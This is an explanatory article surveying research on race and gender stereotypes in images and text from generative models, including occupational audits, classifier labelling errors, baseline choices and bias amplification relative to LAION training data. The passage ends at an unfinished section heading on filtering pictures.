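# Stereotyped portrayals of race and gender in the output of generative models

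## What counts as a stereotyped portrayal

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, images or video from a written request, called a prompt. People use them to create portraits, story characters, practice patients for medical students and stand-ins for survey respondents. These people are fictional, so the model fills in whatever details the user leaves out, often including race and gender. Researchers who study stereotyped portrayals count and examine these fictional people, compare them with real populations, and study how the portrayals affect people who see them.

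The prompt "a photo of a social worker" names an occupation and nothing else about the person. Researchers call such a prompt underspecified because it leaves race and gender open. The model has to fill them in, since a photograph of a person can hardly avoid showing a face, skin, hair, clothes and an apparent age. Written text can leave a little more out, as a story can follow a social worker for pages without mentioning race. When Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six language models invent characters for *Who Should Be Generated?*, gender was the only attribute they could compare across all six unless the prompt asked for demographic details.

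### From a prompt to one invented person

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work by removing noise. In training, the developers add random noise to a vast number of captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it can predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program converts the prompt into a list of numbers, starts from pure noise, and subtracts the predicted noise in a series of steps, each guided by those numbers. Different starting noise gives a different picture. If the network has learned from its training pictures to connect "social worker" mostly with women, most starting points will lead to a picture of a woman. Each image is one sample from a learned distribution, which consists of all the pictures the model could return for that prompt and the probability of each.

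A language model describes a person one token at a time. Lin (2024) explains in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that tokens are words or parts of words, and that the model generates each one from all the tokens before it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose that after "The social worker picked up" the model gives "her" a probability of 80% and "his" 15%. The program will choose "her" about 80% of the time, and the name and description that follow will then fit a woman. If the user sets the program to always take the most likely token, it will choose "her" every time. Most chatbots are also trained on human ratings of their answers, which can move these probabilities away from those of the original training text.

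A single picture reveals almost nothing about a model because each output is one random sample. Researchers therefore run audits, in which they send a model many fixed prompts and count or code the outputs. If a model depicts women with probability *p*, an estimate of *p* from *n* pictures has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a model that depicts women half the time, the margin of error (two standard errors) is 25 percentage points with 16 pictures and 5 points with 400.

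In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 400 pictures for each of four prompts ("a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", each with the word "photorealistic") using the late January 2026 versions of two commercial image generators. A face classifier labelled 93.7% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. It labelled about 96% of the people from each generator as white. Small changes in wording shifted the OpenAI model's gender split considerably. The prompt "a human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women.

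### Stereotypes, essences and harms

A stereotype is a belief or depiction that ties a trait, role or look to a social group as if it held for the group's members generally. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, add that stereotyping portrays a group's members as alike and as different from everyone else. It also makes anyone who lacks the trait seem a less genuine member. Corvi and colleagues count flattering portrayals, such as the model minority myth, and neutral ones as stereotypes too.

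Essentialism also treats a social category as a fixed inner nature that makes its members alike and explains what they do. Lin gives "Women are nurturing" as an example of essentialist language. It sounds like an explanation of why most nurses are women, rather than just a report of the proportion.

Linguists call sentences of that form generics. They make a general claim about a category without a word such as "some", "most" or "all" to specify how many members it covers. Whether a generic is true does not depend simply on how common the property is. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies of how people interpret generics, with 665 participants. Some participants read a generic about an invented group and estimated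 what percentage of its members had the property. Others read a percentage, from 10% to 100%, and judged whether the generic was true. The studies were designed to extend earlier experiments on animals. In those experiments, people who read a generic took it to cover about 95% of the kind, but the prevalence at which people accepted a generic as true averaged about 70%, and some accepted it at far lower levels.

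The gap was as large for invented groups of people as it was for animals. This is a little surprising, because other participants, who had read no generics, expected the human groups to vary more than the animals. A speaker can thus accept "women are nurturing" because some women are, and a listener can infer from it that nearly all women are.

*Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) cites evidence that people reason from "some" to "most" and even to "all" when a property is striking. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* describes a proposed reason, which is that failing to avoid a harmful kind of thing is a worse mistake than avoiding a harmless one. In three experiments, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found that danger makes people more willing to endorse a generic, but perhaps by less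 than earlier work had suggested. Once people hold a stereotype, counterexamples do little to undo it. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, cite older psychological research in which people classed those who did not fit a stereotype as special cases and kept the stereotype.

Generics do not always lead people to believe that a group has an essence, however. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented people, the Vawnsies. Some children heard generics about bodies (Vawnsies have freckles on their feet), others about customs (Vawnsies love eating red flowers). The researchers then asked about a Vawnsie baby raised by an American woman. Children expected the baby to have the Vawnsie trait 65% of the time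 when the trait was bodily and 27% of the time when it was a custom. Both groups had learned that the trait went with being a Vawnsie, but only the first mostly attributed it to birth. Gender may be a special case, since children across cultures tend to regard it as natural. *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015) describes essentialism about race, religion and nationality as socially transmitted and widely varied across cultures and periods.

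All of these experiments used sentences. A single picture is closer to a specific statement, such as "this social worker is a woman", than to a generic one. To draw a conclusion about women in general, a viewer needs a series of pictures or an existing belief. The experiments did not test whether people treat such a series as they treat a generic statement.

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is depicted or left out, as distinct from denying its members a job, a loan or a service. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied programs that label photographs, and in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* they describe it as harm to the standing of the whole group. Besides stereotyping, they list demeaning a group (treating its members as less worthy of respect), erasing it (failing to recognise it) and reifying it (treating its boundaries as natural and fixed). They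 classify denying people the chance to say who they are as a harm to individuals, whereas *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) classifies it as a representational harm.

There is disagreement about how much evidence a charge of harm needs. Corvi and colleagues separate an output from its effects, but they hold that an output can entrench a harmful social hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, before anyone's beliefs have changed. On that view, the right kind of output is nearly enough to establish harm. Counting pictures cannot show that beliefs changed or that people were treated worse, so anyone who requires that proof needs evidence beyond the outputs.

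### Three faults in a set of portrayals

A set of portrayals can contain the wrong share of a group. One of Balestri's two generators drew mostly women and the other mostly men, so at least one of them must have the wrong share by any single standard for gender. A set can also give a group the wrong role or trait. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that when two older image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, were given terrorist-related prompts, over 90% of the people they drew were Middle Eastern. Finally, a set can show too little variety within a group, so that its members all look or behave alike.

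One of these faults can easily occur without the others. In a hypothetical town, half the social workers are women, women and men do the same tasks, and both groups include people of every working age and style of dress. A user asks for ten pictures of social workers and receives one of the following sets.

| Set | What the ten pictures show | Right share? | Same roles? | Enough variety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
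| A | Nine women of many ages and one man, all doing the same range of work | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Four of five women comfort a child and four of five men sign papers; ages and clothes vary | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Five women and five men share the tasks evenly, but every woman is about 30 and wears the same cardigan | Yes | Yes | No |

An auditor who counted only women would flag set A and pass the other two. Counting gender and race separately can also miss gaps in representation. If the town's social workers are also half Black and half white, a set of five white women and five Black men passes both counts even though it contains no Black women.

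*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the faces from eight image models with estimates of the real population. Two of the models, Kolors and Wan2.1, drew men and women in fairly equal numbers but, like the other six, heavily favoured people between 20 and 39 and rarely drew children or the elderly.

### Three standards, none of them neutral

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows 16 pictures of a bookkeeper generated by the image model FLUX.1-dev. A classifier labelled 13 of the people female and 3 male, and 12 White and 4 Latino. Whether 13 women are too many depends on which of three standards researchers use: the set should match reality, balance the groups, or avoid stereotyped content.

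Whether a model's output matches reality depends on which population it is compared with. Zheng and colleagues had each of six models invent "a CEO in the United States" 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women hold 33.0% of such posts and make up 49.8% of the country's residents, so these models overrepresent women by either measure. A model that returned 40% women would have too many by the first figure and too few by the second. The workforce figure reflects schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, so an auditor who uses it as the target is testing how well a model reproduces their outcome, which is the right test for a simulation of the labour market.

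For open requests, Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident population as the reference, on the premise that everyone who lives in the named place has an equal claim to appear in the invented role. They acknowledge that one can reject this premise. Their stronger point is that a statistic's being accurate doesn't mean models should aim to match it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), which uses US Census data as its reference, shows why this matters. Across models, the pictures of software developers were relatively accurate because they showed few Black and Hispanic people, as the industry has few.

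Balancing the groups avoids copying the labour market. *EmergencyBias* (2026) measures seven image models against an even split of gender, age and skin tone, and all seven depart from it. But an even split depends on how the groups are listed. With three racial categories, each gets a third of the pictures. If one category is divided in two, each of the four gets a quarter, so the divided group's total rises from a third to a half although the population hasn't changed. The case for an even split also depends on the groups' sizes. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) sees a case for equal numbers of men and women, who are about equally numerous, and a much weaker one for equal numbers of heterosexual and homosexual couples. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets users pick the distribution they want, but even its "demographically neutral"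 option involves a choice of target, which is preset to an even split unless the user changes it.

The choice between these two standards can change a result considerably. Zheng and colleagues scored their models' characters by race, religion and sexual orientation, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the target and 1 means no overlap. When they rescored the same characters against an even split instead of population shares, scores for individual combinations of place, role and format changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

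A standard of avoiding stereotyped content judges what the portrayals show and doesn't set a share for each group. Somebody then has to decide which content counts as stereotyped. Many real social workers are women who comfort children, and a rule against showing them that way would misrepresent them. Katzman and colleagues warn that forcing the descriptions of different groups to look alike can deny the part that group membership plays in people's lives, which is itself a form of erasure. A set of portrayals that leaves a group out altogether would also meet the standard, because it contains no stereotyped picture of that group.

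Whether a picture counts as stereotyped depends partly on its purpose. An illustration of who does social work today should match the workforce, but a recruitment poster doesn't have to.

### Race and gender as others perceive them

Unlike a real social worker, an invented one has no ancestry and no view of her own race or gender, so these can only be perceived, meaning the categories that a viewer or classifier would assign from her appearance or name. Text can state a character's race or gender explicitly, but pictures usually don't. Zheng and colleagues allowed their labelling software to use only explicit statements in the text and barred it from guessing from names or occupations.

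Balestri treats gender as perceived presentation. The figure of 93.7% women means that DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program with two gender categories, classified that share of the faces as women. Presentation also affects direct measurements of skin colour. The generators often gave women blush and warm make-up, which darkened their measured skin tone, so part of the apparent link between gender and skin tone may come from make-up.

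Katzman and colleagues argue that sorting real people by their looks takes away their say in who they are and reinforces the idea that race and gender are visible facts. The second objection still applies when the person is invented, although there is then nobody to misdescribe. An audit that sorts faces into male and female relies on the same link between looks and category that makes a portrayal recognisable as a stereotype.

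## Pictures of occupations compared with the real workforce

Pictures of a named occupation, unlike pictures of "a person", have an obvious real population to be compared with. Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women, and of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, in several hundred occupations, and most audits of occupational pictures use these figures as their baseline. A model shows stereotype exaggeration if its pictures are more skewed than the real workforce. (Many papers call this amplification, a word they also use for a skew larger than the one in the training data.) For example, 87% of real nurses are women, so a model that draws only women as nurses exaggerates a stereotype. A model that draws 60% of nurses as women also misrepresents the workforce, but in the opposite direction.

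### The first audits

In April 2022, OpenAI published a document on the risks of its image generator DALL-E 2. Gizmodo reported that in the document's examples, the prompt "builder" produced mostly images of men and "flight attendant" mostly images of women.

Later that year, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They labelled the faces with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers and is also a component of Stable Diffusion. They ran CLIP on photographs of real people who had stated their own gender and race, and averaged the numbers for each group. They then gave each generated face the label of the group whose average was closest to the face's own numbers.

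The pictures showed all nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as female, and 99% of software developers as white, compared with 56% of real developers in the United States. A larger share of real cooks than of real chefs are white, yet most of the pictured cooks appeared non-white and most of the chefs white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the pictures reflected occupational prestige as well as existing imbalances. Their race labels are rough, however, because CLIP had to classify every face as white, Black or Asian and so could not label a Latino developer as Latino.

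In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues did not label the pictured people by gender or ethnicity, on the ground that invented people have neither. They generated 210 pictures for each of 146 occupations with each of three systems: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. They then used a program to caption every picture and counted the words "woman" and "man" in the captions. Among captions that mentioned gender, the share describing a woman was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women made up 47% of the real workforce.

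Their other method compared the pictures directly instead of describing them in words. They made 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that combined a gender with an ethnicity, and used software to sort these into 24 groups of similar images. They checked which group each occupational picture most resembled. The table shows how often that group came largely from prompts with the word "woman". Each row covers a fifth of the occupations, ranked by their real share of women.

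| Occupations | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce's share of women in occupations with very few or very many women, but underrepresented women in mixed occupations. DALL-E 2 greatly underrepresented them in nearly all occupations. These percentages only approximate the share of women, since a picture of a woman can be placed in a different group, but ranking the three systems by the captions gives the same order.

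Luccioni and colleagues repeated the exercise for groups that came from prompts with the word "Black". The real share of Black workers rose from 4.7% in the lowest fifth of occupations to 22.1% in the highest, while the share of DALL-E 2's pictures in those groups stayed between 3% and 6%. Bianchi and colleagues had seen a range of skin tones in DALL-E's occupational pictures and credited OpenAI's safeguards. They were describing selected examples, so Luccioni and colleagues' count is better evidence, although OpenAI may also have changed the system between the two studies.

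### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether successive versions of one model improve. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL (SDXL) and 3 Medium, released between 2022 and 2024. They chose twenty occupations, ten they classed as historically male and ten as historically female, and wrote five prompts for each, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". Each model generated 20 pictures per prompt, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 pictures across the four models. DeepFace, the face-analysis program that Balestri used, labelled 76.4% of the people as men.

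For these twenty occupations, the average share of women was 50.35% in 2023, according to the Bureau's figures, with a range from 4% of construction workers and mechanics to 95% of preschool teachers. Since each occupation contributes the same number of pictures, an accurate set would be about half women. The actual set was 23.6% women, roughly 27 percentage points too low.

Women are 82% of American social workers, but DeepFace labelled only 22 of Stable Diffusion 2.1's 100 pictures of social workers as women. The gap is 60 percentage points (Gupta and Brown give it as 62), far more than the margin of error of about 8 points for 100 pictures.

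This error differs from the one Bianchi and colleagues described. In the ten male-dominated occupations, women average 20% of real workers but made up about 5% of those pictured, so the pictures exaggerated a real majority of men. In the ten female-dominated occupations, women average 81% of real workers but made up only 42% of those pictured. A stereotype of social work as women's work would have raised the share of women in the pictures. If the labels are right, these models default to men when depicting workers in general.

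The table gives the results by version. The last column shows what Gupta and Brown call the stereotype score, the average distance of an occupation's pictures from an even split of men and women. The bottom row, calculated from their workforce figures, shows the results for a set of pictures that matched the workforce exactly.

| Pictures | Labelled men | Shortfall of women against the workforce | Stereotype score |
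|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 29.1 |
| A perfectly accurate set | 49.7% | 0 points | 31.0 |

The share of men rose up to SDXL and then fell, though the difference between the two oldest versions is small enough to be due to chance. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium does no better than version 1.5 on the stereotype score. But a set of images that matched the workforce exactly would score worse than either, because every real imbalance counts as a fault. The newest version is clearly the closest of the four to the real workforce, so the paper's title is a fair description of SDXL but slightly too harsh for its successor.

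Nearly all of that improvement came in the female occupations, where the share of men fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2%. In the male occupations it stayed at around 95%, and pilots became 98% male, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. By contrast, *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark with different prompts, found that seven of eight image models, including SDXL, were relatively balanced by sex, the exception being Stable Diffusion 1.5. It found much larger skews by race.

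### Errors in the labels

One of the two authors checked DeepFace on 50 randomly chosen pictures and agreed with it on 48. An error rate of 4% can't turn an even split into 76% men. But the sample contains only two or three pictures of each occupation, so it could easily miss a large error confined to a few occupations.

DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, but many of those labels appear to be wrong. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six openly available models, including SDXL, and labelled every picture by eye. None of SDXL's 500 nurses was a man, and the 2,500 nurses from the other five models were all women.

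*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. The study covered all 575 occupations on the Bureau's list with five models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Its gender labels came from a different program, which had been correct on 228 of 229 test photographs. Across the five models, women made up an average of 96% of the people pictured in nursing jobs and 90% of those in social jobs. DeepFace, by contrast, labelled 42% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's nurses and 45% of its social workers as men.

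Differences in the prompts may explain part of this. Vandewiele and colleagues asked for portraits, while two of Gupta and Brown's five wordings asked for someone in a workplace, where the face is likely to be smaller. Two of Gupta and Brown's technical choices could also have caused false labels. They ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width Vandewiele and colleagues used, and set DeepFace to return a label even when it can't find a face. Forty mislabelled nurses per model would be only 2% of all the pictures, so their check of 50 pictures could not have ruled out that many errors.

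There is good evidence that generated pictures overrepresent men in male-dominated occupations. Girrbach and colleagues also found that pictures of most occupations showed almost only men, with about 1% women in construction jobs and close to none among installers. It is much less certain that the pictures underrepresent women in female-dominated occupations, and the 22% figure for social workers is equally uncertain.

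The hand count also covers more recent models. Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1, both from 2025, drew every surgeon as a man and every nurse as a woman, in 500 images of each occupation per model. Women are 22% of American surgeons and men are 13% of American nurses, so these two models exaggerate both stereotypes as far as possible. FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, drew 77% of its surgeons and 83% of its hospital directors as women, but it also drew no male nurses.

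### Doubtful baselines

A workforce figure is useful only if it describes the same people as the prompt. For "scientist", Gupta and Brown used the Bureau's broad category of life, physical and social science occupations, which is 48% female. The models drew between 1% and 18% women, at least 30 points too few. But Gupta and Brown's own figures show that women are about 75% of psychologists and only 20% of physicists. If "scientist" in the prompt means someone like a physicist, the model that drew 18% women was almost accurate.

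"Cleaner" is harder still because the Bureau counts janitors, about 29% female, separately from maids and housekeepers, about 89% female. Gupta and Brown combined the two into a figure of 46%. Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners in the models' pictures, which is too few by either Bureau figure, but the shortfall could be anywhere from 9 to 81 percentage points. Gupta and Brown also counted cleaners among the female occupations, although women are a minority in their own baseline. Without cleaners, the share of men in the pictures of female occupations falls from 57.6% to about 54%.

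Whether the pictures over-represent white people depends on the population they are compared with. DeepFace labelled 59.1% of the 8,000 people as white, and Gupta and Brown concluded that no model was substantially diverse, but they gave no population figure for comparison. About 59% of Americans are white and not Hispanic, so white people are not over-represented relative to the US population. However, 59% would be far too high for the world population, and the prompts name no country.

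DeepFace's labels differ from the US population in the shares of Latino and Asian people. It labelled 6% of the people in the pictures as Latino, compared with about a fifth of Americans, and about 16% as Asian or Indian, more than twice the Asian share of the US population. These figures are uncertain because the check of 50 pictures covered only gender. A face is also poor evidence that someone is Latino, which US statistics treat as an ethnicity that people of any race can have.

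### Sensitivity to wording

The results of an audit that uses one prompt per occupation may partly reflect that prompt's wording. Gupta and Brown tried five wordings and found that the share of men varied across them by an average standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for version 3 Medium. They concluded that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing, but each share comes from only 20 pictures. Even if wording had no effect, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split occupation and about 5 for one that is 95% male. Several female occupations were also closer to an even split in the pictures from version 3 Medium, which alone would raise its average standard deviation.

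Vandewiele and colleagues used 100 pictures per wording, which gives much firmer results. They asked for either a plain portrait or one described as "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew 21% of its paramedics as men when asked for a "beautiful" portrait and 94% when asked for a "corporate" one. For surgeons in FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 5% and 67%. Qwen-Image's surgeons were all men, whatever the wording. In HiDream-I1-dev, another 2025 model, "corporate" lowered the share of men among hospital directors, from 72% in plain portraits to 25%.

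These adjectives describe a different kind of picture, so some change is expected. Replacing one neutral phrase with another usually has less effect. Girrbach and colleagues varied "a person" with "someone", "an individual", "a friend" and "a colleague" across 3,217 prompts and found only slight average effects. Balestri found a striking exception when GPT Image 1.5 switched to mostly women for the word "someone". His prompts gave no other details about the person, and the choice of pronoun or noun may matter less when a prompt includes an occupation or activity.

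### Commercial models

Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five occupations. DeepFace labelled 80% of the programmers, 70% of the firefighters, 65% of the cleaners, 35% of the nurses and all of the construction workers as men. The average, 70%, is close to the workforce average of 67% because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The pictures overrepresented women among firefighters (30%, compared with 8% in the workforce) and men among nurses (35%, compared with 13%). With so few pictures, the margin of error for most of the occupations is about 20 points, and the figure for nurses depends on the same doubtful labels as before.

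In Balestri's audit, the prompts for the two later systems, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, named no occupation, so his results can't show how either system draws a social worker. The natural baseline is a population instead of a workforce. Both sets of images were almost entirely white, unlike any large population. DeepFace labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian, and it labelled 38 of GPT's as Black and 6 as Asian. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

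Balestri measured skin tone without relying on race labels. His software corrected each picture for coloured lighting, using the background as a reference, and masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It then found the dominant colours of the remaining skin and matched them to standard scales. One of these is the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to the sun. It runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest).

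Depending on the prompt, 89% to 94% of the people in GPT's images had one of the two palest skin types, and fewer than 1% had one of the three darkest. For Gemini, 28% to 69% had one of the two palest types and 8% to 25% had one of the three darkest. Type VI, the darkest, never exceeded 0.5% for any prompt in either system. DeepFace nevertheless labelled almost everyone in both sets white. Some of the difference in skin tone between the two systems may come from the make-up on Gemini's mostly female faces.

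### Software that guesses gender

Many researchers object to any program that guesses gender from a face. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) collects their objections. Two are that these programs deny people a say in how they are classified and that they reinforce the link between gender and appearance. Katzman and colleagues said the same about sorting people by their looks. Critics also object that wrong guesses harm people, most often transgender people, and that most of the programs offer only two labels, which leaves out non-binary people. Dong and Wang accept all of these objections. They hold that a prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and that every gender prediction does so to some degree.

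They separate legitimacy from validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. An oppressive state could build a perfectly accurate classifier to single people out for mistreatment, but the accuracy would not make the classifier legitimate. Similarly, they argue that a guess nobody has the right to impose on a person can still contribute to a valid count.

The argument relies on the writer Julia Serano's distinction between sexism that targets women and femininity and sexism that targets people who depart from gender norms. The first kind often depends on how others perceive someone. For example, a non-binary person whom a street harasser takes for a woman suffers the same abuse as a woman. Counts of perceived gender can therefore reveal this kind of sexism. They are of little use for studying the second kind, and classifying people this way contributes to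 it.

This view is easiest to defend for invented people, because perceived gender is the only gender they have. The objection about reinforcing norms still applies. Dong and Wang think that grouping similar pictures, as *Stable Bias* does, weakens the objection, but they doubt that any method can avoid predicting gender altogether. The captioning program in that audit used a gendered word in almost 98% of its captions, which supports their doubt.

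None of this makes every classifier's output valid. Dong and Wang ask auditors to specify whose perception they mean and to use the cues people rely on, such as hair and clothing, instead of the face alone. They recommend reporting only totals, and adding up the program's probabilities instead of assigning each picture to a category. A face rated 55% likely to be male would then add 0.55 to the count of men, not 1. They also recommend comparing the results with an independent measure. DeepFace's results for nurses do badly on that test, since labelling by eye and a different program both found almost no men.

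For a picture of a nurse or a social worker, the perception that matters is that of the people who will see it. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), an earlier audit of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used both human and automated raters for this kind of judgement. Vandewiele and colleagues had people rate all 15,000 of their pictures, but the raters were four researchers at one French laboratory.

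## Following a skewed picture back to its training data

Comparing generated pictures with labour statistics can show that a model exaggerates a real imbalance, but not where the exaggeration comes from. The training pictures may already be more skewed than the workforce, or the model may add to the skew. Bias amplification, in the strict sense, means outputs more skewed than the training data, so measuring it requires access to that data.

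Few developers give access to their training data. The early versions of Stable Diffusion are an exception, because Stability AI trained them on pictures from LAION-5B, a public list of 5.86 billion web images with their captions. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, the company disclosed little more than that it had used "a wide variety of data", as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

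### The bias amplification paradox

Several studies had reported that image models exaggerate the imbalances in their training data, though it is not obvious why a model that learns to match its data would do so. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines this for 62 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers took a random sample of 500 pictures from LAION whose English captions named it, and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 generate 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work". CLIP, the network that also encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts, labelled the gender of the people in both sets. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and CLIP agreed with the majority on 98%.

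Their formula for amplification in a given occupation is

|generated % female − 50| − |training % female − 50|.

Each term is a distance from an even split, so a positive result means the generated pictures are further from even than the training pictures. In the paper's example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the output, which gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points of amplification.

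But only some of the training captions state the engineer's gender. Women are 40% of the engineers whose captions state a gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. The prompt doesn't state a gender, so it resembles the second group of captions. Compared with that group, amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

These figures are illustrative. In the paper's full results, women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample and at most 2.6% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, whichever prompt was used. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites the drop from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, although Seshadri and colleagues chose it to show how apparent amplification can disappear.

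### Captions that name a gender

The two groups of captions differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Linguists call this markedness. A caption writer is more likely to specify "female mechanic" than "male mechanic", since readers will assume a mechanic is a man. In the training sample, 68% of the female mechanics had captions that indicated their gender, compared with 30% of the male ones. (The count includes pronouns and first names as well as words such as "woman", so not every case is a deliberate label.)

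Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the sample. Removing the captions that indicate gender leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so women's share of the remaining mechanics drops to about 9%. Across occupations, the more women the training pictures contained, the less often the captions indicated that someone was female, with a correlation of −0.46.

Race may work the same way. Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions for pictures of white people often don't mention race because whiteness is treated as the default.

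Captions differ from test prompts in other ways. A random sample of captions containing "president" includes the heads of companies and sports organisations, whereas Stable Diffusion mostly draws heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a separate language program to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. For "president", these mostly came with pictures of world leaders, often American presidents. Average amplification fell as the captions became more like the prompts, as the table shows.

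| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample that mentions the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Only those that state no gender | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| The closest to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| The closest to the prompt, without a stated gender | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

About two-thirds of the original figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 thus came from comparing dissimilar texts. The remaining 4.35 points varied with the prompt. For "A photo of the face of", the remainder was 1.11 points, which could be due to chance, but for "A portrait photo of" it was 8.72 points.

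Some of the remaining amplification may come from wording differences that the matching missed. Seshadri and colleagues tested this by using the training captions as prompts. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions that state no gender. The second figure is more informative because most captions in the full sample specified a gender. Both figures are small, but too large to attribute to chance. The rest may come from the model itself, including its text encoder, CLIP. The study couldn't isolate CLIP's contribution because its training data is not public.

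### A faithful copy can still be skewed

A user who asks for an engineer and gets one woman in ten pictures can't tell from the pictures whether the model amplified a skew in its training data or copied it. The 10% figure is women's share of the engineers whose gender caption writers saw no need to mention, not their share of all the engineers in the training pictures. A model that reproduces it has adopted the writers' assumptions about what an engineer normally looks like.

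The averages also exclude occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other. Women were 65% of the supervisors in the training sample but only 5% to 18% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The formula can't describe this change because it doesn't account for the direction of a skew. Five occupations switched in both versions, whichever prompt was used. Supervisors, dentists and painters went from mostly women to mostly men, while assistants and authors went the other way.

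*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a later study, covered many more categories. It used software to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in an earlier, smaller LAION collection. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", it compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight-line relationship between the two shares explained 64% of the variation in version 1.1's output and 63% in version 1.4's.

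This is strong evidence that training data largely determines which categories come out as more female. A straight-line fit doesn't measure amplification, because a model that doubled every imbalance would also fit perfectly. Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from the larger LAION-5B, so the match between data and model is approximate.

The same test was inconclusive for race because too few captions paired the categories with people who weren't white. But among pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole collection, and the share labelled Black was about 1.5 times as high. This might help explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew mostly Middle Eastern people for terrorist-related prompts, but nobody has traced the generated pictures to particular training data.

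### Selecting and filtering pictures

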